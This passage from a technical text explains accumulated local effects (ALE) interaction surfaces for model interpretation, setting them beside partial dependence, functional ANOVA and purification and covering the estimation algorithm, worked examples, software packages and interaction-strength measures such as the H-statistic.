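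The decomposition of a model with eleven features has 2,048 components: the average, 11 main effects, 55 pure pairwise interactions and 1,981 higher-order effects. The theorem does not limit how much of $f$ lies in the higher-order effects, which in practice are not plotted.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof treats each calculation as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. The operator $L_J$ turns a function into its uncentred accumulation for the features in $J$. So $L_{12}f$ is the surface $h$ from before, $L_1f$ is the uncentred curve for $x_1$, and $L_\emptyset f$ is the average prediction. If $I$ leaves a function unchanged and we apply operators from right to left, the pure interaction term is $H_{12}(f)$, where

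$$H_{12}=(I-L_\emptyset)(I-L_1-L_2)L_{12}$$

A function does not change when a feature it does not contain moves, so accumulating along that feature gives zero. Hence $L_1L_2=0$ and $L_{12}L_1=0$. Accumulating twice along the same feature gives the same result as accumulating once, so $L_1L_1=L_1$. This is because the first accumulation produces a curve that starts at zero, and adding up the changes in that curve rebuilds it.

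These rules are enough to find the main effect of $x_1$ on the pure interaction term. The factor $(I-L_\emptyset)$ only subtracts a constant, which $L_1$ ignores, so

$$L_1H_{12}=(L_1-L_1L_1-L_1L_2)L_{12}=(L_1-L_1-0)L_{12}=0$$

Similarly, $L_{12}H_{12}=L_{12}$, so the pure interaction term of a pure interaction term is the same term. The construction works similarly for higher orders, subtracting lower-order effects one order at a time.

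The components add up to $f$ because Apley and Zhu define the effect of all $d$ features together as whatever remains after subtracting every smaller effect. The components are also unique because the operators that produce them are linear. Suppose some other components $f_J$ also add up to $f$ and have the property in the theorem. Applying $H_{12}$ to their sum leaves only $f_{12}$, so $f_{12}$ must equal $H_{12}(f)$.

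### Components can still be correlated

Apley and Zhu call this property "orthogonality-like" because the operators combine like projections onto perpendicular spaces. The property concerns ALE effects and does not make the components uncorrelated. In $f=x_1+x_2$, for example, the two main effects are as correlated as the features are.

A main effect can also be correlated with the pure interaction term. For the product $x_1x_2$ of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, that correlation is $\rho/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.57 at $\rho=0.8$. The variances of the components then do not add up to the variance of the prediction. At $\rho=0.8$, each main effect has a variance of 0.32 and the interaction has a variance of 0.13, for a total of 0.77. The prediction has a variance of 1.64, and covariances between the components account for the difference. We therefore cannot interpret the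 variance of an ALE component as its share of the model's variance.

### What ALE recovers

Additive recovery extends from main effects to interactions. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the ALE interaction of each pair equals the interaction term in the model's formula plus functions of single features. These functions don't affect second differences, so the ALE surface has exactly the same second difference as the model across any rectangle, however the features are correlated. The guarantee applies only to the highest order of interaction in the model, so it doesn't cover pair terms if the model has a three-way interaction.

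If no term of $f$ contains both features in a pair, their ALE interaction is exactly zero. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $x_2$. Averaging predictions over observations with similar $x_1$ and $x_3$ would show a strong apparent interaction between them, because $x_3$ is close to $x_2$. In ALE, changing $x_3$ doesn't change any prediction, so every second difference for $x_1$ and $x_3$ is zero, and so is every average of those differences. The guarantee applies only to the fitted model. If the learning algorithm had used $x_3$ in place of $x_2$, $f$ would contain an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, and ALE would show it.

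Multiplicative recovery concerns models that are products. Suppose $f(x)=a(x_J)\,b(x_{\setminus J})$, where $x_{\setminus J}$ denotes the features outside $J$, and the two groups of features are independent. Then

$$f_{J,\mathrm{ALE}}(x_J)=a(x_J)\,\mathbb{E}[b(X_{\setminus J})]+\text{lower-order functions}$$

so ALE finds the right shape up to a constant factor. Partial dependence has this property even when the two groups are dependent. Apley and Zhu doubt that this is an advantage, since it is unclear whether anyone should want multiplicative recovery in that case.

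### When a pair term vanishes

The constant factor can be zero, which is why the pure interaction term of $x_1$ and $x_2$ vanishes in $f=x_1x_2x_3$ if $x_3$ is independent of both and has a mean of zero.

The other correlations determine what happens to the rest of the function. If all three features are independent with means of zero, every main effect and every pair term is zero, and the whole function is a third-order effect. An analyst would then see three flat curves and three flat surfaces, even though the model's predictions vary a great deal.

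If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the decomposition is $x_3$ times that of $x_1x_2$:

$$x_1x_2x_3=\rho x_3+\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1)x_3+\frac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-1)x_3+x_3\Big[x_1x_2-\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)\Big]$$

The terms on the right are the main effect of $x_3$, its interactions with $x_1$ and with $x_2$, and the three-way interaction. Someone who looked only at pairs would find that $x_3$ interacts with both other features and would find no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, although the formula is symmetric in all three features.

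The pair term vanishes exactly when $x_3$ averages zero at every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_3$ instead averages $\gamma x_1$, so does the mixed derivative, which equals $x_3$. The surface then contains $\frac{\gamma}{2}x_1^2x_2$, which has a different shape from $x_1x_2$. This is why multiplicative recovery requires independence.

### Interactions do affect ALE main effects

According to the documentation of the R package *ale*, one advantage of ALE over partial dependence is that interactions between a model's variables do not change ALE values.

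An ALE main effect can come entirely from an interaction. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the product $x_1x_2$ has main effects of $\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1)$ and $\frac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-1)$. In the model $f=x_1+x_2$, the ALE curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with a slope of 1. Adding $x_1x_2$ changes the slope to $1+\rho x_1$. At $\rho=0.8$, the curve falls as $x_1$ increases wherever $x_1$ is below −1.25, which covers about 11% of observations. Even without correlation, adding the product would change the slope if $x_2$ had a nonzero mean, in both ALE and partial dependence.

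A narrower version of the claim is correct. Interactions among other features do not affect the ALE curve for $x_1$, since they cancel when only $x_1$ changes. Adding a doubly centred interaction would also leave the curve unchanged, but only because double centring removes main effects by definition.

### Centred partial dependence

Other decompositions also write $f$ as a sum of main effects and interactions, but make different quantities zero. The simplest one subtracts the two partial dependence curves from the two-feature partial dependence surface and centres the result. For a model with two features, this gives a pure interaction term that averages to zero over $x_1$ at every fixed $x_2$, and over $x_2$ at every fixed $x_1$.

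These averages use the marginal distribution of each feature, as if the features were independent. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kong and Kim, 2025) imposes the same condition on a model while fitting it, and cites a theorem that this condition determines every component uniquely. With three or more features, ordinary partial dependence differs slightly from the paper's decomposition, because partial dependence preserves any correlation among the features it averages over.

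For $f=x_1+x_2$, centred partial dependence gives an interaction of zero and main effects of $x_1-\mu_1$ and $x_2-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the feature means. The case for the method is that correlation between two features cannot move part of their interaction into the main effects. Apley and Zhu, citing a 1995 thesis by Roosen, accept that treating dependent features as independent can help separate direct and indirect effects. However, the method still requires extrapolation.

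### Functional ANOVA for dependent features

Functional ANOVA splits a function into effects of increasing order. Its classical version assumes independent features and computes each effect from conditional averages. With correlated features, the classical formula fails even for an additive model. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the average of $x_1+x_2$ at a given $x_1$ is $(1+\rho)x_1$, which has the same slope as an M plot. Subtracting this and the matching term for $x_2$ leaves an interaction term of $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$ in a model that has no interaction.

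Hooker proposed a version for dependent features in 2007. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state it as a problem of finding the components that best reproduce $f$ over the joint distribution of the data. Each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. For a pair this means

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12}(X_1,X_2)\mid X_1]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[f_{12}(X_1,X_2)\mid X_2]=0$$

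At each value of a feature, ALE makes the average slope of the interaction term zero, whereas Hooker's method makes the term's average value zero, so that average doesn't depend on the feature.

The condition applies only to nested sets of features. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) gives the case of three features, where the main effect of $x_1$ must be uncorrelated with the interactions that involve $x_1$. It may still be correlated with the interaction of $x_2$ and $x_3$, or with another main effect.

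Hooker's method does not require main effects to be uncorrelated, so one of Apley and Zhu's arguments for ALE does not apply to it. They correctly say that any functional ANOVA with uncorrelated main effects gets $f=x_1+x_2$ wrong when the features are correlated. For this function, the main effects $x_1-\mu_1$ and $x_2-\mu_2$ and a zero interaction satisfy all of Hooker's conditions. Because the decomposition is unique, these are the components his method gives. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, ran 50 simulations of a linear model with two pairs of correlated features, and their interaction estimates were close to zero.

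Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists and is unique if the joint density is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of the product of the marginal densities. Data scattered closely around a line violate this condition because the corners away from the line are almost empty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but it excludes the kind of data for which Apley and Zhu designed ALE.

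Apley and Zhu's practical objection is stronger. Hooker's method needs an estimate of the joint density of all the features and must solve for all the components at once, whereas ALE computes any single effect by differencing, averaging and adding. Ferrere and colleagues have since made the computation easier by building each interaction from products of polynomials divided by the pair's joint density. When we average such a function over $x_2$ at a fixed $x_1$, the joint density cancels and the polynomial in $x_2$ integrates to zero. An analyst can then estimate the main effects and pair terms by ordinary regression, using densities of only one or two features.

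On six real data sets, the main effects and pair terms of their decomposition together accounted for 85% to 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. This suggests that higher-order effects are often modest, though the figures were not computed with ALE. Their theory requires a density bounded away from zero on a whole rectangle, and they have not yet analysed how accurate the estimates are.

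### Purification

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem. Some models, such as boosted trees with at most two splits per path, already consist of main effects and pair interactions. But part of a main effect can be moved into an interaction table without changing any prediction, so the same model can have contradictory descriptions. Purification moves that part back into the main effects until every row and column of the interaction table has a weighted mean of zero. This is Hooker's condition for binned features, with weights that the analyst chooses.

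As an example, the tree predicts 1 when both features are high and 0 otherwise, and 40% of observations have both features high, 40% have both low, and 10% fall in each mixed combination. The row for high $x_1$ contains 0 and 1, with a weighted mean of 0.8. The algorithm subtracts 0.8 from both entries and adds it to the main effect of high $x_1$. The columns for low and high $x_2$ then have means of −0.16 and 0.16. Removing these gives the rows for low and high $x_1$ new means of 0.096 and −0.096, and the algorithm continues alternating between rows and columns. Each step multiplies the size of the means by 0.6, the correlation between the features, so strongly correlated features need many steps. The table ends up as follows.

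| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| $x_1$ high | −0.4 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, one pass is enough and the entries are 0.25 and −0.25. The second difference is 1 in both cases. For $f=x_1+x_2$, purification sets every entry of the interaction table to zero, even if the table originally held the whole function, and leaves the two centred main effects.

Interactions are purified because they can otherwise mislead. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on Californian house prices, and the raw interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error. They also revisited a simulation study that had concluded that random forests are bad at learning interactions. After purification, all the simulated designs with an interaction had the same interaction strength, but their main effects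 differed by a factor of up to three. The forests had learned interactions more easily when the features also had strong main effects.

Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should follow the true distribution of the data, but that distribution has to be estimated. Equal weights are simpler and count rare combinations of feature values as much as common ones. In a model they trained to imitate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights.

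### Choosing between the decompositions

| Decomposition | What is zero for the pure interaction term | Distribution | Interaction in $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | Its mean, and its average slope in each feature at every value of that feature | Joint | 0 |
| Centred partial dependence | Its average over either feature with the other fixed | Each feature's own, as if independent | 0 |
| Hooker; Ferrere and colleagues | Its average value at every value of either feature | Joint | 0 |
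| Purification | The weighted mean of every row and column | Chosen by the analyst | 0 |

All four also give the same main effects for $x_1+x_2$, so we can't use this function to choose between them. They all assign zero interaction to any two features that never appear together in a term of $f$. In a model without three-way interactions, their pair terms differ only by functions of single features.

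The three decompositions give different results for the product $x_1x_2$. For standard normal features with $\rho=0.8$, the main effect of $x_1$ is zero under partial dependence, $0.40(x_1^2-1)$ under ALE and $0.49(x_1^2-1)$ under Hooker's conditions. The variance of the interaction term is 1.64, 0.13 and 0.08 respectively. The last figure is the mean squared error of the best additive approximation to the model on data with this distribution. Hooker's decomposition is therefore the natural choice for measuring how much accuracy would be lost by replacing the model with an additive one. ALE would overstate that loss by more than half, and partial dependence by a factor of about twenty. ALE suits questions about how predictions respond to small changes in a feature, because it averages those responses and needs no density estimate.

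## Estimating the interaction surface from data

ALE doesn't require a density estimate, but its definition contains conditional expectations under an unknown distribution and a limit in which the bins become infinitely narrow. To compute it from data, Apley and Zhu replace the limit with one fixed grid and the conditional expectations with averages over the observations in each cell. The rest of the calculation follows the definition.

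### The algorithm

The analyst supplies the fitted model $f$, a table of $n$ observations, a pair of features $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the number of bins $K$.

1. Cut the range of each feature into $K$ bins at its quantiles. For $x_1$, a fraction $k/K$ of the observations lie at or below the edge $z_k$, and $z_0$ is just below the smallest observation. The edges for $x_2$ are $w_0,\dots,w_K$.
2. Cross the two sets of bins to form a grid of $K^2$ cells. Count the observations $n(k,m)$ in the cell formed by bin $k$ of $x_1$ and bin $m$ of $x_2$.
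3. For each observation, compute four predictions, one with $x_1$ and $x_2$ at each corner of its cell, leaving all the other features as they are. Combine the four into a second difference.
4. Average the second differences within each cell.
5. Add up these averages along both axes, so that each corner of the grid gets the sum over all cells below and to the left of it.
6. Compute the main effects of this accumulated surface. For $x_1$, take the rise of the surface across each bin, average it over $x_2$ with the cell counts as weights, and add up the averages from the left. Do the same for $x_2$.
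7. Subtract both main effects from the surface.
8. Subtract the mean of the result over the observations, again weighting by the cell counts.

In symbols, an observation in cell $(k,m)$ whose other features are $r_i$ has the second difference

$$\Delta_i=\big[f(z_k,w_m,r_i)-f(z_{k-1},w_m,r_i)\big]-\big[f(z_k,w_{m-1},r_i)-f(z_{k-1},w_{m-1},r_i)\big]$$

Steps 4 and 5 estimate the uncentred accumulation:

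$$\hat h(k,m)=\sum_{k'=1}^{k}\sum_{m'=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n(k',m')}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cell }(k',m')}\Delta_i$$

Step 6 gives the main effect of $x_1$, where $n_1(k')$ is the number of observations in bin $k'$ and $\hat h(0,m)=0$:

$$\hat h_1(k)=\sum_{k'=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_1(k')}\sum_{m=1}^{K}n(k',m)\big[\hat h(k',m)-\hat h(k'-1,m)\big]$$

Steps 7 and 8 finish the calculation:

$$\hat g(k,m)=\hat h(k,m)-\hat h_1(k)-\hat h_2(m)$$

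$$\hat f_{12}(k,m)=\hat g(k,m)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\sum_{m'=1}^{K}n(k',m')\,\hat g(k',m')$$

Only step 3 uses the model. After that, the algorithm does arithmetic on a table of $K^2$ numbers, using the number of data points in each cell.

Each quantile bin of a feature holds about $n/K$ observations, but the number in each cell can vary. When the features are correlated, some cells are empty and step 4 has nothing to average there, so the software has to fill them with values from neighbouring cells. Repeated values also reduce the number of bins. In the bicycle data, the weather variable takes only four values and the hour of the day takes 24, so Apley and Zhu's software merges duplicate edges and reduces a requested grid of 100 by 100 to 23 by 3.

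The estimator gives a value at each corner of the grid. Inside a cell, the formula uses the value at the upper right corner, while plotting functions usually draw smooth contours between the corners. Apley and Zhu prove that the estimator is consistent under mild conditions, meaning that it converges to the theoretical surface as the bins narrow, provided that the sample grows fast enough for each cell average to converge. Their proof shows that a large enough sample size exists for every $K$, but it doesn't give a formula for that size.

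### A grid worked by hand

In this example, $f=x_1x_2$, both features have bin edges at 0, 1 and 2, and there are ten observations: four at (1, 1), one at (1, 2), one at (2, 1) and four at (2, 2). Each bin includes its right edge, so every observation sits at the upper right corner of its cell. The correlation between the features is 0.6.

All four cells have a second difference of 1. For the cell with corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2), for example, it is $(4-2)-(2-1)=1$. The model has no other features, so all observations in a cell have the same second difference and step 4 changes nothing. If the model were $x_1x_2x_3$ and the four observations at (1, 1) had $x_3$ values of 1, 1, 2 and 4, their second differences would also be 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the cell average would be 2.

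Adding up the cells gives 1 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 2), 2 at (2, 1) and 4 at (2, 2). These sums equal $f$ because $f$ is zero along the left and bottom edges of the grid.

For the main effect of $x_1$, start with the bin from 0 to 1. Across this bin, the accumulated surface rises by 1 where $x_2=1$ and by 2 where $x_2=2$. Four of the five observations in the bin have $x_2=1$, so the average rise is

$$\frac{4\times1+1\times2}{5}=1.2$$

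Across the bin from 1 to 2, the surface again rises by 1 or by 2, but now four of the five observations have $x_2=2$:

$$\frac{1\times1+4\times2}{5}=1.8$$

The accumulated main effect is therefore 1.2 at $x_1=1$ and 3.0 at $x_1=2$. By symmetry, it is the same for $x_2$.

| Point | Observations | Accumulated | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | After subtraction | Pure interaction term |
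|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The mean of the second-to-last column over the ten observations is −1.8, and subtracting it (adding 1.8) gives the last column.

To put the model back together, we also need its average prediction and its own main effects. The average is $(4\times1+2+2+4\times4)/10=2.4$. Since the accumulated surface equals $f$ here, the uncentred main effects of $f$ are also 1.2 and 3.0. Their mean is 2.1, which leaves −0.9 and 0.9 after centring. The parts then add up to $f$ at every point:

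- (1, 1): 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 1
- (1, 2) and (2, 1): 2.4 − 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 2
- (2, 2): 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 4

The sum is exact because every observation lies on a corner of the grid. With real data, the main effects of $f$ use the observed values of the other feature, whereas step 6 uses bin edges. For a model with two features, the parts then add up to $f$ only approximately, and the error shrinks as the bins narrow.

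As in the theoretical version, the choice of starting edge does not affect the interaction. Moving the edge from 0 to 0.5 would change the accumulated values to 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.25, but the last column would still be 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. The interaction does depend on how many observations fall at each point. If they were spread evenly over the four points, each average rise would be 1.5, and the interaction would be 0.25 at (1, 1) and (2, 2) and −0.25 at the other two points.

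### Computational cost

Predictions usually take up most of the running time, so we can compare methods by counting them. ALE needs two predictions per observation for one feature and four for a pair, regardless of $K$. Partial dependence sets the features to every grid point for every observation, which takes $Kn$ predictions for one feature and $K^2n$ for a pair. For a pair, partial dependence therefore needs $K^2/4$ times as many predictions as ALE, or 625 times as many at $K=50$.

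The difference in computation between ALE and partial dependence grows with the data. More observations allow a finer grid, and keeping the same average number per cell means increasing $K^2$ in proportion to $n$. The computation then grows in proportion to $n$ for ALE and $n^2$ for partial dependence.

Apley and Zhu timed both methods on the neural network for bicycle rentals, using $K=100$ and an ordinary laptop.

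| | ALE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Under 1 second | About 5 seconds |
| Pair of features | Under 1 second | About 8 minutes |

The running times are consistent with the number of predictions each method requires. With 17,393 observations, a partial dependence surface requires about 174 million predictions, so the laptop made roughly 360,000 per second. At that rate, the 69,572 predictions for an ALE surface would take about a fifth of a second.

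Few people would draw a partial dependence surface with 10,000 grid points. *Package 'ALEPlot'*, Apley's manual for the R package that accompanies the method, uses 20 or 30 points per feature in its examples, which reduces the ratio to 100 or 225. An analyst could also average over a random sample of the rows. ALE would still require less computation, but the difference may not matter for a single pair and a fast model. It matters more for a slow model or a long list of pairs.

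Apley and Zhu recommend stacking all $4n$ modified rows into one table and calling the model's prediction function once, which is typically orders of magnitude faster than calling it for each row in a loop. Computation is still slow if the prediction function itself is slow. In tripartio's *ale ALEPlot*, a comparison of two R packages, ALE plots for boosted trees on census data are slow to compute for this reason, even with 600 trees instead of the original 6,000.

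### Ordering categories

Steps 1 to 5 require each feature's values to have an order, so that an observation can move to the next edge and the changes can add up along the axis. The values of a feature such as country or type of home have no natural order, so someone has to choose one. Each category then replaces a bin edge.

The order of the categories matters because ALE moves observations between neighbouring categories. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and type of home, and studios measure 20 to 50 square metres, apartments 30 to 150 and villas 120 to 600. Alphabetical order places studios next to villas. Computing ALE then requires predictions for villas of 30 square metres and studios of 400, the kind of extrapolation that ALE should avoid. If apartments come between studios and villas, most of the moves are plausible.

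Apley and Zhu therefore place categories next to each other if their observations have similar values of the other features. For each pair of categories, they measure how much the distribution of every other feature differs and add up the differences. For a numerical feature, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. For a categorical feature, their package takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions (*R/ALEPlot.R*). Both measures run from 0 to 1. Multidimensional scaling then orders the categories by placing them along a line so that the distances between them match the summed differences as closely as possible.

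This ordering is only a rule of thumb. It compares one feature at a time, so it misses differences that appear only in combinations of features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also 1 whenever two distributions do not overlap, so it is the same for a small gap as for a large one.

In *Package 'ale'*, the manual for a newer R package, Okoli advises against ordering categories by similarity. By default, ale uses the order in which the user listed the categories, or alphabetical order for plain text. Okoli objects that ALEPlot calculates the distances from every column in the data, including those the model doesn't use, so an irrelevant column can change the order. This is a real problem, but users can easily avoid it by supplying only the features to which they fitted the model, as Apley's manual instructs.

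Okoli also writes that the order affects only how the results are listed and interpreted, not how well ALE tells effects apart. This holds if the model is additive in the category and extrapolates well, because the difference between two categories is then the same for every observation. With an interaction, the order can change both the main effect and the pure interaction term. For example, suppose the prediction is $x$ in category C and 0 in categories A and B, the categories are equally large, and $x$ averages 0 in A and 4 in both B and C. ALEPlot averages each step over the observations in the two neighbouring categories. In the order A, B, C, the step from A to B is 0 and the step from B to C is 4, so C is 4 above A. In the order A, C, B, the step from A to C is the average of $x$ over A and C, so C is only 2 above A.

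If the categories have a meaningful order, such as small, medium and large, that order is usually best because the reader can follow the plot. Otherwise, ordering them by similarity is safer than ordering them alphabetically.

A pair with one categorical feature can take eight predictions per observation instead of four, because ALEPlot moves each observation both to the next category up and to the next one down.

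### Software

Packages differ in whether they handle pairs at all and in how they present the result.

| Package | Second-order ALE | Result for two features |
|---|---|---|
| ALEPlot (R) | Yes | Pure interaction term, centred on zero |
| ale (R) | Yes | Pure interaction term, shifted by the median response by default |
| scikit-explain (Python) | Yes | Pure interaction term |
| alibi (Python) | Not documented | Two separate main-effect curves |

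ALEPlot, the original implementation, accepts two numerical features, or a categorical one followed by a numerical one, and uses 40 bins per feature by default. Apley and Zhu write that the package can plot either the pure interaction term or the joint effect surface, but version 1.1 returns only the pure term. A user can get the joint surface by running the package on each feature separately with the same $K$, which produces the same bin edges, and then adding both curves and the average prediction to the interaction table.

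The code also departs slightly from the published formulas. Its grid starts at the smallest observation instead of just below it. In step 6, it averages the rise of the surface at the lower and upper edges of the other feature's bin, whereas the formula uses only the upper edge. In step 8, it also averages over the corners of each cell. Applying these averages to the grid worked by hand changes the interaction from 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2 to 0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.55, so the value at (2, 2) changes sign. Both versions have a second difference of 1 and differ only by functions of single features. The discrepancy shrinks as the bins become narrower, but on a coarse grid two correct programs can give visibly different surfaces.

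The R package ALEPlot is no longer maintained. Its listing (Apley, 2018) dates the latest version to May 2018 and shows problems that needed fixing by June 2025. CRAN, the main R archive, had removed ALEPlot by August 2025, according to the release notes for the ale package on the package site R-universe.

Okoli's ale is the more active alternative, with version 0.6.0 built in November 2026. It computes main effects by default and pairs on request, including pairs of categorical features. By default, it uses up to 10 intervals per numerical feature for a pair and up to 1,000 for a main effect. According to the release notes, its results are identical to ALEPlot's except for non-numerical features with some types of prediction, such as log-odds. The package is still in beta, and new versions may break older code, according to its CRAN description.

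By default, the ale package adds the median response to the interaction, which makes its output easy to misread. R-universe's *Introduction to the ale package* uses a random forest that predicts diamond prices. The median price is 3,365 dollars, so values of 3,361 and 3,375 dollars for the quality of the cut and the width of the diamond's top are interactions of −4 and +10 dollars. Because they look like predicted prices, the output can be mistaken for a joint effect surface. Centring the output on zero removes the median.

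In tripartio's comparison, both R packages analyse the same neural network, fitted to 5,000 simulated observations of four independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The response formula contains one interaction, $13.86(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$. This product is already doubly centred, so it is itself the correct surface, and it ranges from about −3.5 to 3.5. The plots from ale show an effect only for the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$. The pairs with $x_3$ are blank, even though $x_3$ has a strong main effect.

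Seldon's *ALE*, the documentation for the Python package alibi, describes only the effects of single features. Passing the function a list of two features produces two curves, not a surface. Seldon also recommends leaving out categorical features because ALE has no consistent definition for them, and calls any results for them misleading. This recommendation is stricter than either R package's approach, though the example with categories A, B and C shows why a developer might take this view.

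## Measuring the strength of an interaction

An interaction surface shows where two features depart from additivity, but it is hard to judge by eye which of two surfaces shows the stronger interaction. Analysts therefore often reduce each surface to a single number. Zhu and Apley suggest the variance of the pure interaction term over the data. Double centring gives this term a mean of zero, so its variance is simply its mean square:

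$$V_{12}=\mathrm{Var}\big[f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}(X_1,X_2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f_{12,\mathrm{ALE}}(X_1,X_2)^2\big]$$

To estimate it, we square the interaction in each cell and average the squares, weighting each cell by its number of observations:

$$\hat V_{12}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}n(k,m)\,\hat f_{12}(k,m)^2$$

In the ten-observation grid for $f=x_1x_2$, the interaction is 0.4 for four observations, −0.4 for two and −0.2 for four, so

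$$\hat V_{12}=\frac{4\times0.16+2\times0.16+4\times0.04}{10}=0.112$$

The square root of the interaction variance, 0.33, is in the units of the prediction. To see whether the interaction is large for this model, we divide its variance by the variance of the predictions. The model predicts 1 for four observations, 2 for two and 4 for the other four, so the predictions have a variance of 1.84. The ratio is 0.112/1.84, or 6.1%. We call this the ALE share, although it is not strictly a part of a whole. On such a coarse grid, it also depends on the software. The extra averaging in the ALEPlot package gives values with a variance of 0.072, a share of 3.9%.

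### Range and average deviation

Squaring gives a lot of weight to a few large values. Okoli (2023), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, proposes two measures that are easier to interpret. The ALE range runs from the smallest to the largest ALE value. The ALE deviation is the mean absolute ALE value, weighted by the number of observations. Okoli demonstrates both on single features, but the formulas also work for a pair of features if cells replace intervals. On the grid, the range is −0.4 to 0.4 and the deviation is 0.32.

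The range does not depend on how many observations have the extreme values. In a model that Okoli fitted to the average mathematics scores of 160 schools, the effect of the pupils' mean socioeconomic status ranges from −6.8 to 2.6 points, but its average deviation is only 1.06. A few unusual schools can determine the range even when the effect is modest for most others.

Okoli also converts both measures to percentiles of the response, so they can be compared across data sets with different units. For example, an effect of 0.42 points would move a median school past about 6% of all schools. The conversion suits main effects better than interactions, because an interaction corrects an additive prediction that may be far from the median.

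None of these measures is exactly zero when there is no real effect. Okoli added a column of random numbers to the school data, and its average deviation was 0.36, close to the 0.38 for whether a school was public or Catholic. Okoli gives no general thresholds for a strong effect, because what counts as strong depends on the application, and instead compares each effect with those of random columns.

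### Why the variances do not add up

The grid also shows why the ALE share is not a true share. Each main effect is −0.9 for half of the observations and 0.9 for the other half, so its variance is 0.81. The three components have a total variance of

$$0.81+0.81+0.112=1.732$$

which is 0.108 less than the prediction variance of 1.84. The components are correlated, and the difference is twice the sum of their covariances:

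$$2\,(0.486-0.216-0.216)=0.108$$

The two main effects have a covariance of 0.486 because the features are correlated, so the effects tend to be high or low together. Each main effect has a covariance of −0.216 with the interaction. The total is close to 1.84 only because the positive and negative covariances nearly cancel.

Because ALE components are only "pseudo-orthogonal", as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) puts it, the ALE share can even exceed 100%. Suppose the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8 and the model is

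$$f=x_1x_2-0.488\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

The squared terms are additive, so the interaction is the same as for $x_1x_2$ and has a variance of 0.130. But the squared terms cancel most of the variation in the product, leaving a prediction variance of only 0.079. The interaction's share of the prediction variance is therefore 164%.

Zhu and Apley argue that importance measures should not have to add up to the prediction variance. In the model $f=x_1+x_2$ with a correlation of −0.95, the predictions have a variance of only 0.1 because the features nearly always offset each other. Importances that added up to 0.1 would make both features look negligible, although a unit change in either still changes the prediction by 1. These individual effects matter particularly if someone later controls the features separately and breaks the correlation. This is a good reason to accept variances that do not add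 up, but it is then safer to report the interaction variance and the prediction variance alongside their ratio.

### The H-statistic

The best-known measure of interaction strength uses partial dependence. Friedman and Popescu introduced it in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Let $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_{12}$ be the partial dependence functions for each feature and for the pair, all centred to have a mean of zero over the data. Then

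$$H_{12}^2=\frac{\sum_i\big[F_{12}(x_{i1},x_{i2})-F_1(x_{i1})-F_2(x_{i2})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{12}(x_{i1},x_{i2})^2}$$

The numerator measures what remains of the pair's joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. On the grid, the separate effects are −0.75 and 0.75. The remainder is 0.1 at (1, 1) and (2, 2) and −0.4 at the other two points. Its variance is 0.04, and $H^2$ is 0.04/1.84, or 2.2%.

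In models with more features, the denominator includes only the joint effect of the pair. If $f=10x_3+0.1x_1x_2$ and all three features are independent and standard normal, $H^2$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, but their interaction accounts for only 0.01% of the prediction variance. Friedman and Popescu point out that the statistic does not necessarily reflect the importance of an interaction. It is useful for detecting even minor interactions, but to find the influential ones, they recommend dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions instead. The documentation of the R package *hstats* recommends the square root of the mean squared numerator, which is in the units of the prediction and easier to compare between pairs.

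Correlation alone can also push $H^2$ above 1, even when we know the model exactly, although the *hstats* documentation attributes such values to extrapolation. For $x_1x_2-0.488(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ at a correlation of 0.8, the partial dependence interaction is the whole product $x_1x_2$, which has a variance of 1.64. Dividing this by the prediction variance of 0.079 gives an $H^2$ of about 21.

Computing the statistic requires evaluating the pair's partial dependence at all $n$ observations, which takes $n^2$ predictions, so *hstats* samples 500 rows by default. Even then, the joint effect of one pair takes 250,000 predictions, whereas the ALE interaction takes 2,000 for the same rows.

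### The interaction strength of a whole model

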